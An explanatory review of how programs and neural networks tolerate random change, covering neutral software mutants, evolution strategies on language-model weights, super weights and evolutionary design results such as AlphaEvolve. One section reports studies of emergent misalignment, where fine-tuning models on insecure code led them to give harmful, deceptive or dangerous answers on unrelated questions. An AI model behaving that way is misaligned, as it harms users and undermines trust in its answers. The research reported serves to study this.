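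Depending on the project, 18.5% to 89.4% of the mutants that passed every test had changed something the same tests could have detected by checking more values. When a difference reached the test code, the run failed about 29% of the time in jline-reader, a library for reading typed commands, and 60% to 95% of the time in the other nine projects.

These percentages do not measure damage directly. Some of the differences were probably harmless, like those in bubble sort's internal variables. Other mutants may do harm only on inputs the tests never use. Roughly a quarter of these mutations are harmless in small programs with thorough tests, but in large programs the true share could be well below the measured one.

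### Which Java code tolerates change

Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019), in *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*, repeated the Schulte study on six widely used Java libraries, adding, deleting and replacing statements at random. Of the mutants that compiled, 23.9% passed, which they take as confirmation of Schulte's result. But Schulte and colleagues define robustness as a share of all mutants, and by that definition the Java figure is 13%. The table reports both Java studies on the same basis.

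| Study and type of edit | Mutants | Compiled | Passed | Passed, of all | Passed, of compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrand and colleagues, statements | 180,207 | 98,225 | 23,445 | 13% | 24% |
| Petke and colleagues, single statements | 61,066 | 15,946 | 10,312 | 17% | 65% |
| Petke and colleagues, single lines | 73,301 | 6,855 | 4,537 | 6% | 66% |

The compiler rejected 91% of the random line edits before any test ran. Many of these edits broke the grammar of the language, for example by removing one of a pair of brackets.

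Among edits that do compile, the pass rates in the two studies differ, at 24% and 65%. Petke and colleagues suggest that this is because they edited only frequently used methods, while Harrand and colleagues edited whole classes. Petke and colleagues' weaker testing may also contribute. They ran only the tests that they had linked to the edited method, and half of the methods had just one such test, whereas Harrand and colleagues required a mutant to pass the library's entire test suite.

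More tests do not always expose more damage, however. Harrand and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of tests that run a statement and the chance that changing it is harmless. They then studied dozens of neutral mutants by hand to find out which kinds of code tolerate change:

- Some code has many acceptable results. A hash method, for example, turns an object into a number for quick lookup, and any number will do if it is always the same for that object. One mutant deleted a line from such a method and still worked.
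- Some code only saves time. A mutant that stopped storing a computed piece of text had to compute it again at each request, but the text was the same.
- Some code repeats work. One method filled in a missing value before calling two others that each did the same, so deleting the first check changed nothing.
- Some code provides optional features. In Gson, a library that converts Java objects to text, a mutant removed the body of a method that makes descriptions of data types storable. The method ran about 6,000 times across 624 tests, and all of them passed.

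The Gson mutant could also reflect weak tests, since anyone who needs to store those descriptions might be unable to. Harrand and colleagues identified some of the mutants they examined as plain bugs, most of them in code that only one test runs.

Method calls and variable assignments tolerated change best. An extra assignment often has no effect because the program overwrites the value a few lines later. Statements that return a method's result tolerated change poorly, which fits the earlier finding that faults close to the output are likely to affect it.

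Harrand and colleagues used these patterns to design gentler mutations. When they made a loop go through its items in reverse, 73% of the mutants that compiled passed. When they replaced one type of data collection with another offering the same operations, 58% passed. One failing mutant replaced an ordered collection with an unordered one in code that relied on the order. Robustness can therefore exceed 50% in ordinary software if the mutations fit how programmers organise code.

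Predicting which methods will tolerate random edits is harder. Petke and colleagues compared pass rates with several measures of a method, including its length and its numbers of branches and possible execution paths. None correlated strongly with tolerance, so there is little sign that longer methods in ordinary code are safer to mutate than shorter ones.

### Deep changes in an image-processing program

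Most of these tests call a small part of a program directly. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, Langdon (2024) instead mutated VIPS, a C image-processing program with deeply nested function calls, and checked the output of the whole program. More than 53% of the mutants compiled and gave identical output, but failed disruption propagation (FDP) accounted for only about 10%.

If both figures are shares of all mutants, about 43% left the output unchanged because the mutated code never ran or altered nothing when it ran, which is four times as many as FDP explains. The remaining 47% failed to compile, stopped with an error or changed the output.

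Among the mutations that did alter something, almost none of those more than 30 nested function calls deep affected the output, unless the program detected an error. This result comes from one program on one benchmark, but it extends Langdon's account from evolved trees to code that people wrote.

Langdon's result seems to conflict with the finding by Du, Palepu and Jones that once a mutation had altered a method's state, the difference reached the test code in 85% to 93% of runs. Du, Palepu and Jones, however, counted any difference in the memory that a test could reach, and most tests of this kind call the code they check fairly directly. Langdon checked only the final output, after the data had passed through many more functions.

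### What this means for testing and repair

A test that checks only a program's final output will therefore miss most faults in deeply nested code. Tests that call the inner functions directly are more likely to catch them, as are assertions, which are checks in the code that stop the program when a value is wrong. Langdon had to set aside the errors that VIPS detected internally, which shows that such checks can expose a deep fault before its effects disappear.

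Mutants can also show where tests are weak. Petke and colleagues propose deleting statements and counting how often the tests still pass. They passed most often, over 80% of the time, in a diagnostic tool called arthas, where the researchers had only three methods to work on and one test for each. But many neutral mutants are harmless, and a programmer who examined every one would waste a lot of time. According to Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2023), in *Please fix this mutant*, modern systems therefore try to show developers only a few mutants worth acting on.

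Automated program repair uses the same kinds of edit to fix bugs. A repair program makes many modified copies of a faulty program and keeps any copy that passes the old tests and a new one that exposes the bug. Schulte and colleagues cite an early system, GenProg, that fixed 55 of 105 bugs this way. They suggest that robustness helps explain its success, because a repair must leave the rest of the program working, and about a third of random edits do.

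Finding an edit that also removes a bug is much harder. In the planted-bug experiment, where each program had five bugs, one in 266 neutral mutants fixed a bug. If a third of all mutants are neutral, that is about one in 800 mutants overall. A repair that passes the new test may still be wrong. Deletion is the edit most likely to pass, but deleting a faulty feature can satisfy a test without restoring what the feature should do. By contrast, programmers' changes usually add more code than they remove.

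Most of those changes also consist of several edits, and the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with each added edit. Petke and colleagues counted 405,950 possible single-statement edits to the frequently used methods of JUnit, a testing library. Those edits form about 165 billion ordered pairs, too many to test one by one.

Neutral mutations could make this search easier by letting a program change step by step without breaking. *Neutral Networks Enable Distributed Search in Evolution* (Renzullo, Forrest and Moses, 2017) describes a neutral network of 201 variants of look, a small program that searches a dictionary. All the variants kept the original's working functions, and some also fixed a bug. There were several different fixes, which appeared in separate clusters of the network. Renzullo and colleagues infer that many searchers starting in different places would do better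 than one. The clusters are weak evidence for this, because descendants inherit a variant's fix and would form a cluster with it anyway. The more useful finding is that a search could reach several fixes within a few harmless mutations of the original.

Petke and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue from their million patches that randomly copying and deleting code will not scale to repairs that need many edits, and that progress will require edits designed for particular kinds of fault. Some researchers now use language models to propose edits, as in GI-Agent, a system on the programme of *The 15th International Workshop on Genetic Improvement @ICSE 2026* (2026).

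## What random changes do to the weights of large neural networks

A trained neural network has no statements to delete or subtrees to swap. It consists of a fixed series of calculations and a long list of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Large language models have billions of weights. To mutate one, researchers usually add a small random number to every weight at once:

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$$

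Here θ is the list of weights, each entry of ε is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. A common choice for σ is 0.001.

### The size of a mutation

Each weight changes by about 0.001, but the model as a whole moves much further. The length of the move is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, which is σ√d for d weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, this gives

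$$0.001 \times \sqrt{7{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 84$$

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) show in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that this length has a standard deviation of only σ/√2, or about 0.0007. All the mutated copies of a model are therefore almost exactly the same distance from the original.

| Weights | Length of the move when σ = 0.001 | σ that gives a length of 22 |
|---|---|---|
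| 0.5 billion | 22 | 0.001 |
| 7 billion | 84 | 0.00027 |
| 32 billion | 179 | 0.00012 |

Researchers comparing small and large models have to state whether they hold fixed σ, the typical change to each weight, or the length of the whole change. If σ is fixed, the 32-billion-weight model moves eight times as far as the smallest one, so if its performance still drops less, it really is more robust. If the length is fixed, each of its weights changes only an eighth as much, and it could look more robust for that reason alone. Fisher's geometric model fixes the length, whereas most experiments on language models fix σ.

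Whether σ or the total length of the noise better predicts the damage depends on how many directions affect performance. According to *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026), the distance that noise moves a model along any one fixed direction depends on σ, not the number of weights. In the 7-billion-weight model, noise of total length 84 typically moves the model only about 0.001 along a direction chosen in advance. If performance depends on a limited number of sensitive directions, adding weights at a fixed σ should not increase the damage. If performance is somewhat sensitive to every added weight, the damage should grow with the total length.

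### Fine-tuning with thirty random copies

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower task. Most developers do it with methods that calculate a gradient. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, instead used an evolution strategy (ES) on all the weights of models with up to 8 billion of them. In each round they scored 30 noisy copies of the model on a set of problems and applied the usual ES update, but with each copy's score R rescaled to a value Z:

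$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad Z_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

N is the number of copies, α sets the length of the step, and μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the copies' scores. Z is negative for copies that score below the average, so the step also moves the model's weights away from the noise added to those copies. The copies always output the most likely next word, so any difference in their scores came from differences in their weights.

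Earlier work with ES had used 10,000 or more copies for networks of at most a few million weights, and researchers generally assumed that networks with billions of weights would need far more. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with two standard reinforcement learning methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, the player can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table shows accuracy for some of the models, with the reinforcement learning method GRPO for comparison.

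| Model | Before fine-tuning | After GRPO | After ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All the methods tested the same number of answers. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used the same ES settings for all of them. Countdown is a single, narrow puzzle, but *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) later applied ES to mathematics problems with models of up to 32 billion weights. ES improved both the accuracy of single answers and the chance that at least one of many sampled answers was right.

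*Hyper-ES* (2026), however, argues that ES becomes ineffective and unstable when applied directly to the weights of a language model. The results above show that ES does not always fail, but details of the method may cause some of the instability. With only two copies, for example, the formula for Z always gives one copy +1 and the other −1, even if their scores differ by a single answer. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that two copies per round could improve models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights without this rescaling, but that performance fell or collapsed with it.

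A more serious objection is that ES may damage skills that the fitness score does not measure. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues this and criticises Qiu and colleagues for not thoroughly analysing how models degrade as training continues. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give shorter answers, ES changed its outputs less than GRPO did for a similar reward. But they tested the model on more questions of the same kind as those used in training, so the result does not show whether unrelated skills survived.

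### Random copies that beat the original

ES combines many mutations, but single mutations can also improve a model. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola added noise with σ = 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They mapped the effects of 1,000 random perturbations for each model. They also counted how many of 500 perturbed copies of each model matched or beat the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of the smallest model's copies did, compared with 64% of the largest model's. On Countdown, the share was 8% for the smallest model and 60% for the largest.

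This is direct evidence that larger language models tolerate random changes better, because σ was the same for all of them, so the larger models moved further. It is weaker evidence that most mutations improve a large model. When Gan and Isola measured how common improvements were, the models chose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model would match or beat its own earlier score about half the time. Shares of 60% and 64% are not far above that. The share of copies that gained at least five percentage points is a stricter and more convincing measure, and it also rose steadily with model size.

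Training matters as well as size. A method based on these perturbations did nothing for GPT-2, a small early model, and almost nothing for untrained models of any size. Gan and Isola also trained small networks to continue curves. When a network had been trained on many types of curve, random changes to its weights produced a variety of plausible continuations, some better than the original's. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, and random changes could not improve it. An untrained network was robust to small changes, which hardly altered its output, but it was useless at the task.

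The improvements were also specialised. Gan and Isola tested 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and ranked the perturbed copies on each. A copy near the top for one task was often near the bottom for another. They measured this specialisation as one minus the average correlation between the rankings. The measure is 0 if the rankings are identical and about 1 if they are unrelated, and it rose with model size. Noise in the scores would also make the rankings look unrelated, so it could explain part of the rise.

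A mutation that is neutral or helpful on one test can therefore be harmful on another. The share of mutations that leave the whole model as good as before could be much lower than the 64% for GSM8K.

### Whether the gains come from changed weights

Gan and Isola used their perturbations in a method called RandOpt. It perturbs up to 5,000 copies of a model, tests them on 200 problems, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. On GSM8K it raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight model from 79.8% to 87.1%. They interpret such gains as evidence that large models are surrounded by a "thicket" of specialist models, each reachable by a small random change to the weights.

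Some of the gain was superficial. In one run, 19.0% of all questions counted as correct only because the copies put the answer in the required format, and 12.3% were questions the original model had got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then tested whether they depended on changing the weights. Before a language model picks each word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score. They left the weights alone and added random numbers to these scores. Each "copy" had its own set of numbers and used the same set every time it picked a word, on every question, so one copy might always be slightly more likely to pick "therefore" and another slightly less likely. The selection and the voting worked as in RandOpt.

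The table shows accuracy for OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights. The last column shows the accuracy of a simpler method that samples 50 answers from the original model and takes a vote, without selecting any copies.

| Task | Original | Noise in the weights | Noise in the output scores | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
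| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Programming | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| Story writing | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| Chemistry | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

Adding noise to the weights had an advantage because there were 5,000 copies to choose from, compared with 1,000 when noise was added to the output scores. When Dufour and colleagues used 5,000 copies for both methods, they could not distinguish the results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method did better in three of the other six. Most of RandOpt's gain therefore seems to come from producing varied answers, discarding unreliable copies and voting.

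This weakens the case that the thicket explains RandOpt, but it does not affect the counts of single copies. Larger models may still tolerate noise better. Dufour and colleagues tested no language model with more than 7 billion weights, and they do not rule out useful structure near a model's weights.

One of their measurements helps explain the tolerance. They calculated what each perturbation would do if the effects of all the weight changes simply added up, then compared this with what the perturbed model did. At σ = 0.001, the calculation reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which the perturbation changed the model's choice of word. This fell to 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006.

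Small random changes therefore act almost independently, like mutations in the NK model when K is 0, and billions of small effects in opposite directions largely cancel out. As the changes get larger, the effect of each depends more on the others, so a model's robustness at σ = 0.001 poorly predicts its robustness at σ = 0.006.

### Why some models have many improvements nearby

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation for why random changes can improve a network at all. They fine-tuned models in a very simple way, by learning one fixed list of numbers to add to the values leaving each layer, whatever the input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, a widely used method that can adjust the model in far more ways. They conclude that the original models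 already had most of the ability they needed and that fine-tuning mainly made them use it.

A random mutation could have the same effect by luck if a wide enough range of pushes would work. To measure that range, Gröger and colleagues trained pushes for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, and then changed their strength or direction. On average, a push kept at least half its effect at 0.61 to 1.86 times its trained strength, or when turned by up to 50 degrees.

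They then made 300 noisy copies of each model, kept the 20 with the best scores and tested those again on new questions. On GSM8K they found at least one real improvement for 12 of the 18 models. But on average only a fifth of the selected copies still beat the original on the new questions, so most of the apparent improvements were due to luck.

For the nine behaviours, the search never succeeded when the target was in the narrowest quarter, and succeeded in 17% of cases when it was in the widest quarter. The explanation resembles the one for RNA, where evolution tends to find the shapes that many sequences produce. But this explanation is incomplete, because the search usually failed even with the widest targets, and a correlation cannot show that width was the cause.

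### Better models from worse copies

The tolerance that Gan and Isola measured can disappear once a model has specialised. Dailey and colleagues used ES to fine-tune a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on small sudoku puzzles and, separately, on Countdown. They ran 500 rounds with 30 copies each and a σ of 0.001, and scored every copy on the same 800 problems. At several points during fine-tuning, they also made 300 copies at each of several noise levels.

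Before fine-tuning, noise left the average score roughly unchanged. Larger noise made the copies' scores vary more, with some better than the original and some worse. By round 100 of fine-tuning, noise consistently lowered the score. By round 500 the effect was stronger, and the sudoku copies scored several standard deviations below the model they were copied from.

For most of the training, almost every copy was worse than the model it came from, yet the model kept improving. Dailey and colleagues call this the evolution strategies paradox. They also found it in another language model and in an image-recognition network with only 60,000 weights that they trained from scratch, so it does not require a huge model.

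Their explanation has three parts, which a simple formula connects. Near the current weights, the score of a noisy copy is roughly

$$R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon) \approx R(\theta) + \sigma\, g\cdot\varepsilon - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\varepsilon^{T} Q\,\varepsilon$$

where g is the slope of the score and Q describes how sharply it curves downwards in each direction.

**Curvature lowers every copy's score.** On average, the last term lowers a copy's score by σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A random step is about as likely to raise the score as lower it when a model has not specialised in sudoku, because the model is on sloping, uneven ground, but a specialised model is near a peak, where nearly every long step lowers the score. The steps are all the same length, so the copies all lose a similar amount.

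**The copies still differ in useful ways.** Suppose the parent solves 700 problems and three copies solve 600, 610 and 620. The copies' average is 610, so their Z values are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The drop they share doesn't affect Z, so the update moves towards the noise in the third copy and away from the noise in the first. Dailey and colleagues checked that this ranking is informative by applying the same noise at different strengths. Noise that did relatively well at high strength also tended to do relatively well at low strength, where some copies beat the parent.

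**Averaging removes most of the harm.** The random parts of the 30 noise vectors largely cancel, while the parts that point uphill add up. With α at 0.0005, the length of one update is

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} = 0.0005 \times \sqrt{\frac{7{,}000{,}000{,}000}{30}} \approx 7.6$$

The update is one-eleventh as long as the move from the parent to a copy. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the length, so the update loses about 1/120 as much as a copy does. If each copy loses 12 percentage points, the update loses 0.1 points, which a small gain from the slope can outweigh.

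Shortening the step isn't enough on its own. When Dailey and colleagues moved the model a short distance towards the best of the 30 copies instead of averaging them, it improved, but more slowly. If the score changed linearly with the weights and had no random error, a step towards the best of 30 copies would raise the score less than half as much as an averaged step of the same length.

The model improved much more slowly when the noise was reduced to a σ of 0.0001 or 0.00025, even though less noise should let some copies beat their parent. Tiny changes to the weights make scores jump erratically, and when the noise is small, these jumps hide the differences between good and bad directions.

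Even the successful updates are almost entirely random. Of an update's length of 7.6, at most 0.0005 is in the uphill direction, so the model moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. If the steps behave like a random walk, 500 rounds would move the model about 170, twice as far as a single perturbation. Dailey and colleagues note that the drift measured in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) was within a few percent of the random-walk prediction.

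A fine-tuned model can therefore be both fragile and robust. A single random move of length 84 reliably lowers its score, but it can drift further than that in small steps as long as selection corrects the harmful part of each one. Fisher's model predicts this fragility near an optimum, and Elena and colleagues similarly found that fitter digital organisms tend to be less robust.

A randomly changed copy that is worse at sudoku than the fine-tuned model may still be much better at it than the model was before fine-tuning. Dailey and colleagues measured the loss only on the task they had trained, so other skills may not have become more fragile.

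### The worst direction

Noise tests a model's average sensitivity, because it spreads the change over every direction. Someone who chooses the direction can put the whole change where it does the most harm. For a move of length L near a peak, the losses are

$$\text{random: } \frac{L^2}{2} \times \text{average curvature} \qquad \text{worst case: } \frac{L^2}{2} \times \text{largest curvature}$$

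In a model with 7 billion weights, the largest curvature can be enormous without raising the average curvature much. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each weight moves the model about 0.001 along the most sensitive direction, while a change of the same total length made entirely along that direction moves it 84, about 84,000 times as far.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a search for the direction of weight change that would damage a model fastest, with the change kept the same length as random noise. Most random directions were safe, but moving the weights a short distance in the worst direction destroyed every ability tested in every model.

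The same contrast appears when the aim is to repair a model instead of damaging it. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 72 altered questions that a language model got wrong and adjusted the values inside the network while it was answering. Moving the values halfway towards those for the unaltered question corrected 51.4% of the failures, while random adjustments of the same size corrected 2.8%. These adjustments changed the network's temporary values and not its weights, but they show that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect.

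Ordinary fine-tuning also differs from noise. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) finds that fine-tuning concentrates change in a few strong directions far more than random numbers would, although the many weaker directions together hold most of the change. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) compares fine-tuning with noise in models that analyse satellite images. On a scale where higher means that a weight matrix's most important directions survived better, fine-tuning scored 0.39 in one type of layer and 0.37 in another, while random changes of the same size scored 0.67 and 0.72. One small model was an exception. A test with random noise would therefore usually underestimate how much fine-tuning rearranges a network when it changes the weights by the same amount.

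### Single weights that matter

Some models depend heavily on a few individual weights, which researchers call "super weights". In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set these weights to zero and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B and 3,663-fold in the smaller OLMo-1B.

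The damage looked milder on multiple-choice science questions. OLMo-7B's accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because a model that can no longer write sensible text may still rank four given answers fairly well. A weak test can make a broken system look robust, as it can with ordinary software.

Random mutation would almost never reveal this weakness. In OLMo-1B, nine weights caused the largest spikes in the network's internal values on all 1,000 texts that Subramanian and colleagues tried. Even if all nine were critical, deleting one of the model's 1.28 billion weights at random would hit one of them only about once in 140 million attempts. Adding noise would also miss it, because super weights tend to be unusually large, and shifting one by 0.001 changes it far less than deleting it would.

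Subramanian and colleagues deleted weights at locations identified by earlier research in five models, and performance, measured by perplexity, collapsed in all five. In five other models, they deleted the largest weights and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that not all models have such critical weights. They may be right, but size alone is an unreliable way to find these weights, so the search could have missed some.

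The same weights are also hard to improve. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to 26%, about the same as guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A chosen change can also leave a model fluent and capable while altering how it behaves. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. Similar training on the same code had a very different result, so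 the amount of training does not explain the effect.

In the broadest comparison so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They then tested the models on 3,202 items from outside the subject of the training, covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. Those models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the choice of prompts explains the effect.

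Two models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in the kinds they showed. But Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. They also warn that earlier measurements depended heavily on the questions, the model that judged the answers and the cut-off for counting an answer as bad.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to a small group of directions in the network's internal values. These directions exist before fine-tuning and correspond to a kind of character. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model without the harmful training raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that a small, targeted change is enough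 to cause the effect, at least in the models tested.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how stable the effect is. Its experiments also produced misalignment, but the result depended on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, though the cure came largely from a difference in the length of the answers. After the researchers removed that difference, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. This weakens the idea that narrow training changes a model permanently, but it does not make the models look robust, because even accidental features of the data can push their behaviour either way.

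A model can therefore be robust to random noise but not to chosen changes, and this matters for evolution as well as for deliberate tampering. Each mutation in an evolution strategy is random, but selection adds up the small part they have in common. After enough rounds the result is a directed change, so a model's tolerance of any single mutation is a poor predictor of how evolution will change it.

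## What genetic algorithms and genetic programming have achieved

Robustness figures measure how many mutations do no harm, but an evolutionary search also needs some that help. Engineers have used such searches to design antennas, write short numerical programs and, more recently, improve the code that runs data centres. Their results show how large a program a search can improve and how much computation it takes to score the candidates.

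### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three small satellites. Each antenna had to weigh under 165 grams, fit in a space about 15 cm high and 15 cm across, and work at two radio frequencies over a wide range of angles. A contractor designed one by hand while a second team evolved another. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes the evolved antenna.

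The team decided in advance that the antenna would have four identical wire arms, each a quarter turn from the next, so evolution had to design only one arm. They ran two searches, one of which was a genetic algorithm that described the arm with 12 numbers, the coordinates of points along the wire. The other was a GP-style search that evolved a tree of commands, each of which either added a piece of wire or changed the direction of the next piece. These trees could also make the arm branch.

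A simulator scored every design. Simulating the whole satellite would have been slow, so the team modelled its body as an infinite flat plate, then tested the resulting designs on a realistic shape. The genetic algorithm had a population of 50 and ran for at most 100 generations, so it scored at most about 5,000 designs.

The GP-style search also selected directly for tolerance of manufacturing errors. The team simulated each design several times with small random errors in its joint angles and wire thicknesses, and used the worst score. But these errors changed only the antenna's dimensions, and Lohn and colleagues do not report how often deleting or replacing a command ruined a design, so the mutational robustness of the trees is unknown.

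The winning tree used up to a dozen rotations in a row where two would have been enough. This apparent bloat probably gave little protection against mutations. Unlike the inert code in Langdon's trees, each rotation affects the final direction, so changing one would usually bend the arm.

The evolved antenna met the mission's requirements and took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's. When NASA then changed the requirements, the team altered little except the fitness function and had two new prototypes within a month, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden). Three copies of an evolved design flew from March to June 2006. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes the evolved antennas as comparable in performance to the contractor's expert design.

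### The Humies awards

Since 2004, the annual "Humies" have given cash prizes for results of evolutionary search that are "human-competitive". The Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* page sets out the rules. From 2026, a result has to meet at least one of four criteria:

- It would qualify for a patent today.
- A peer-reviewed journal has published it as a new scientific result, regardless of how its authors found it.
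- It beats the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem that is indisputably difficult.
- It wins a regulated competition against people or against programs that people wrote.

Before 2026 the awards had eight criteria, some looser than the current ones. A result could qualify by matching something that was an achievement when first discovered, so an older award may have gone to a rediscovery. No criterion, old or new, concerns how a result responds to mutation.

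The 2025 gold award went to Meyerson, Francon and colleagues for *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, which used a genetic algorithm and evolved neural networks. The silver went to a system in which a language model helps to evolve new optimisation algorithms. Its developers applied these algorithms to designing structures that control light. One bronze award was for improving how cochlear implants stimulate the ear. The 2026 silver award went to a study that used a worldwide fossil record and a search resembling a genetic algorithm to examine how marine life changed around 34 million years ago.

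### A ten-operation program for powers of two

The 2026 gold award went to a system that evolves programs by purely random mutation. Computers cannot calculate functions such as 2^x exactly, so they approximate them with basic arithmetic. Real, Rossini and colleagues (2023), in *AutoNumerics-Zero*, searched for programs that do this accurately with as few operations as possible. For x between 0 and 1, their best program for 2^x is, with its constants rounded,

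$$2^x \approx \left(1 + \frac{501.1}{u + 15142/u - 250.6}\right)^8, \qquad u = x + \frac{5783.5}{x}$$

The total is ten operations when u is calculated once and reused, and the eighth power is computed by squaring three times. Real and colleagues proved that, with the full constants, the relative error is always below 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Earlier approximations with ten operations were over a million times less accurate.

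The search started from empty programs. Each mutation inserted a random operation, deleted an existing one, or reconnected two parts of the calculation. Before scoring a mutated program, the system tuned its constants with a second evolutionary search, which could try up to 1.28 million sets of constants on 1,000 inputs. A mutation could therefore succeed even if it made the old constants wrong. The main experiments took about 6,000 core-days, or 16 years on a single core.

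For the error function, which is common in statistics, a standard method was better than the evolved programs at high accuracy. The evolved programs for 2^x rely on a textbook procedure to extend their results beyond the range 0 to 1.

Real and colleagues do not report what share of mutations were harmless, but few mutations to their best program could be. For example, removing the last squaring would make the program return 2^(x/2), which is 1.41 instead of 2 when x is 1. The system also deleted operations that could not affect the output, and it favoured shorter programs among equally accurate ones. Selection therefore worked against the inert code that makes Langdon's trees so tolerant of mutations, but the search still succeeded.

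### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write the changes instead of making them at random. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop:

1. A person supplies a complete program, marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs the program and returns one or more scores. The marked code can be crude, such as functions that always return the same number.
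2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from an archive and puts it into a prompt, together with other earlier programs, their scores and instructions.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent. Each edit specifies a piece of code to find and the new code to put in its place.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can begin with quick tests and move on to expensive ones only if the results are promising.
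5. Promising programs join the archive, and the cycle returns to step 2. The archive keeps varied programs as well as the highest scorers, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

The first version of AlphaEvolve used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer, better ones. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and typically needs thousands of samples.

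A search that scores fewer candidates can use more compute on each one. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. At that rate, scoring 2,000 candidates would take 200,000 compute-hours, which is reasonable only if the result is valuable enough to justify it.

### Results in computing and industry

The table lists four of the results that Novikov and colleagues report.

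| What AlphaEvolve changed | How the evaluator scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A function that helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres | A simulator that used records of past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| A rule for dividing up large matrix multiplications | Running time on real chips | 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
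| Compiler-generated code for attention, a core calculation in language models | Running time, with outputs checked on random inputs | 32% faster |
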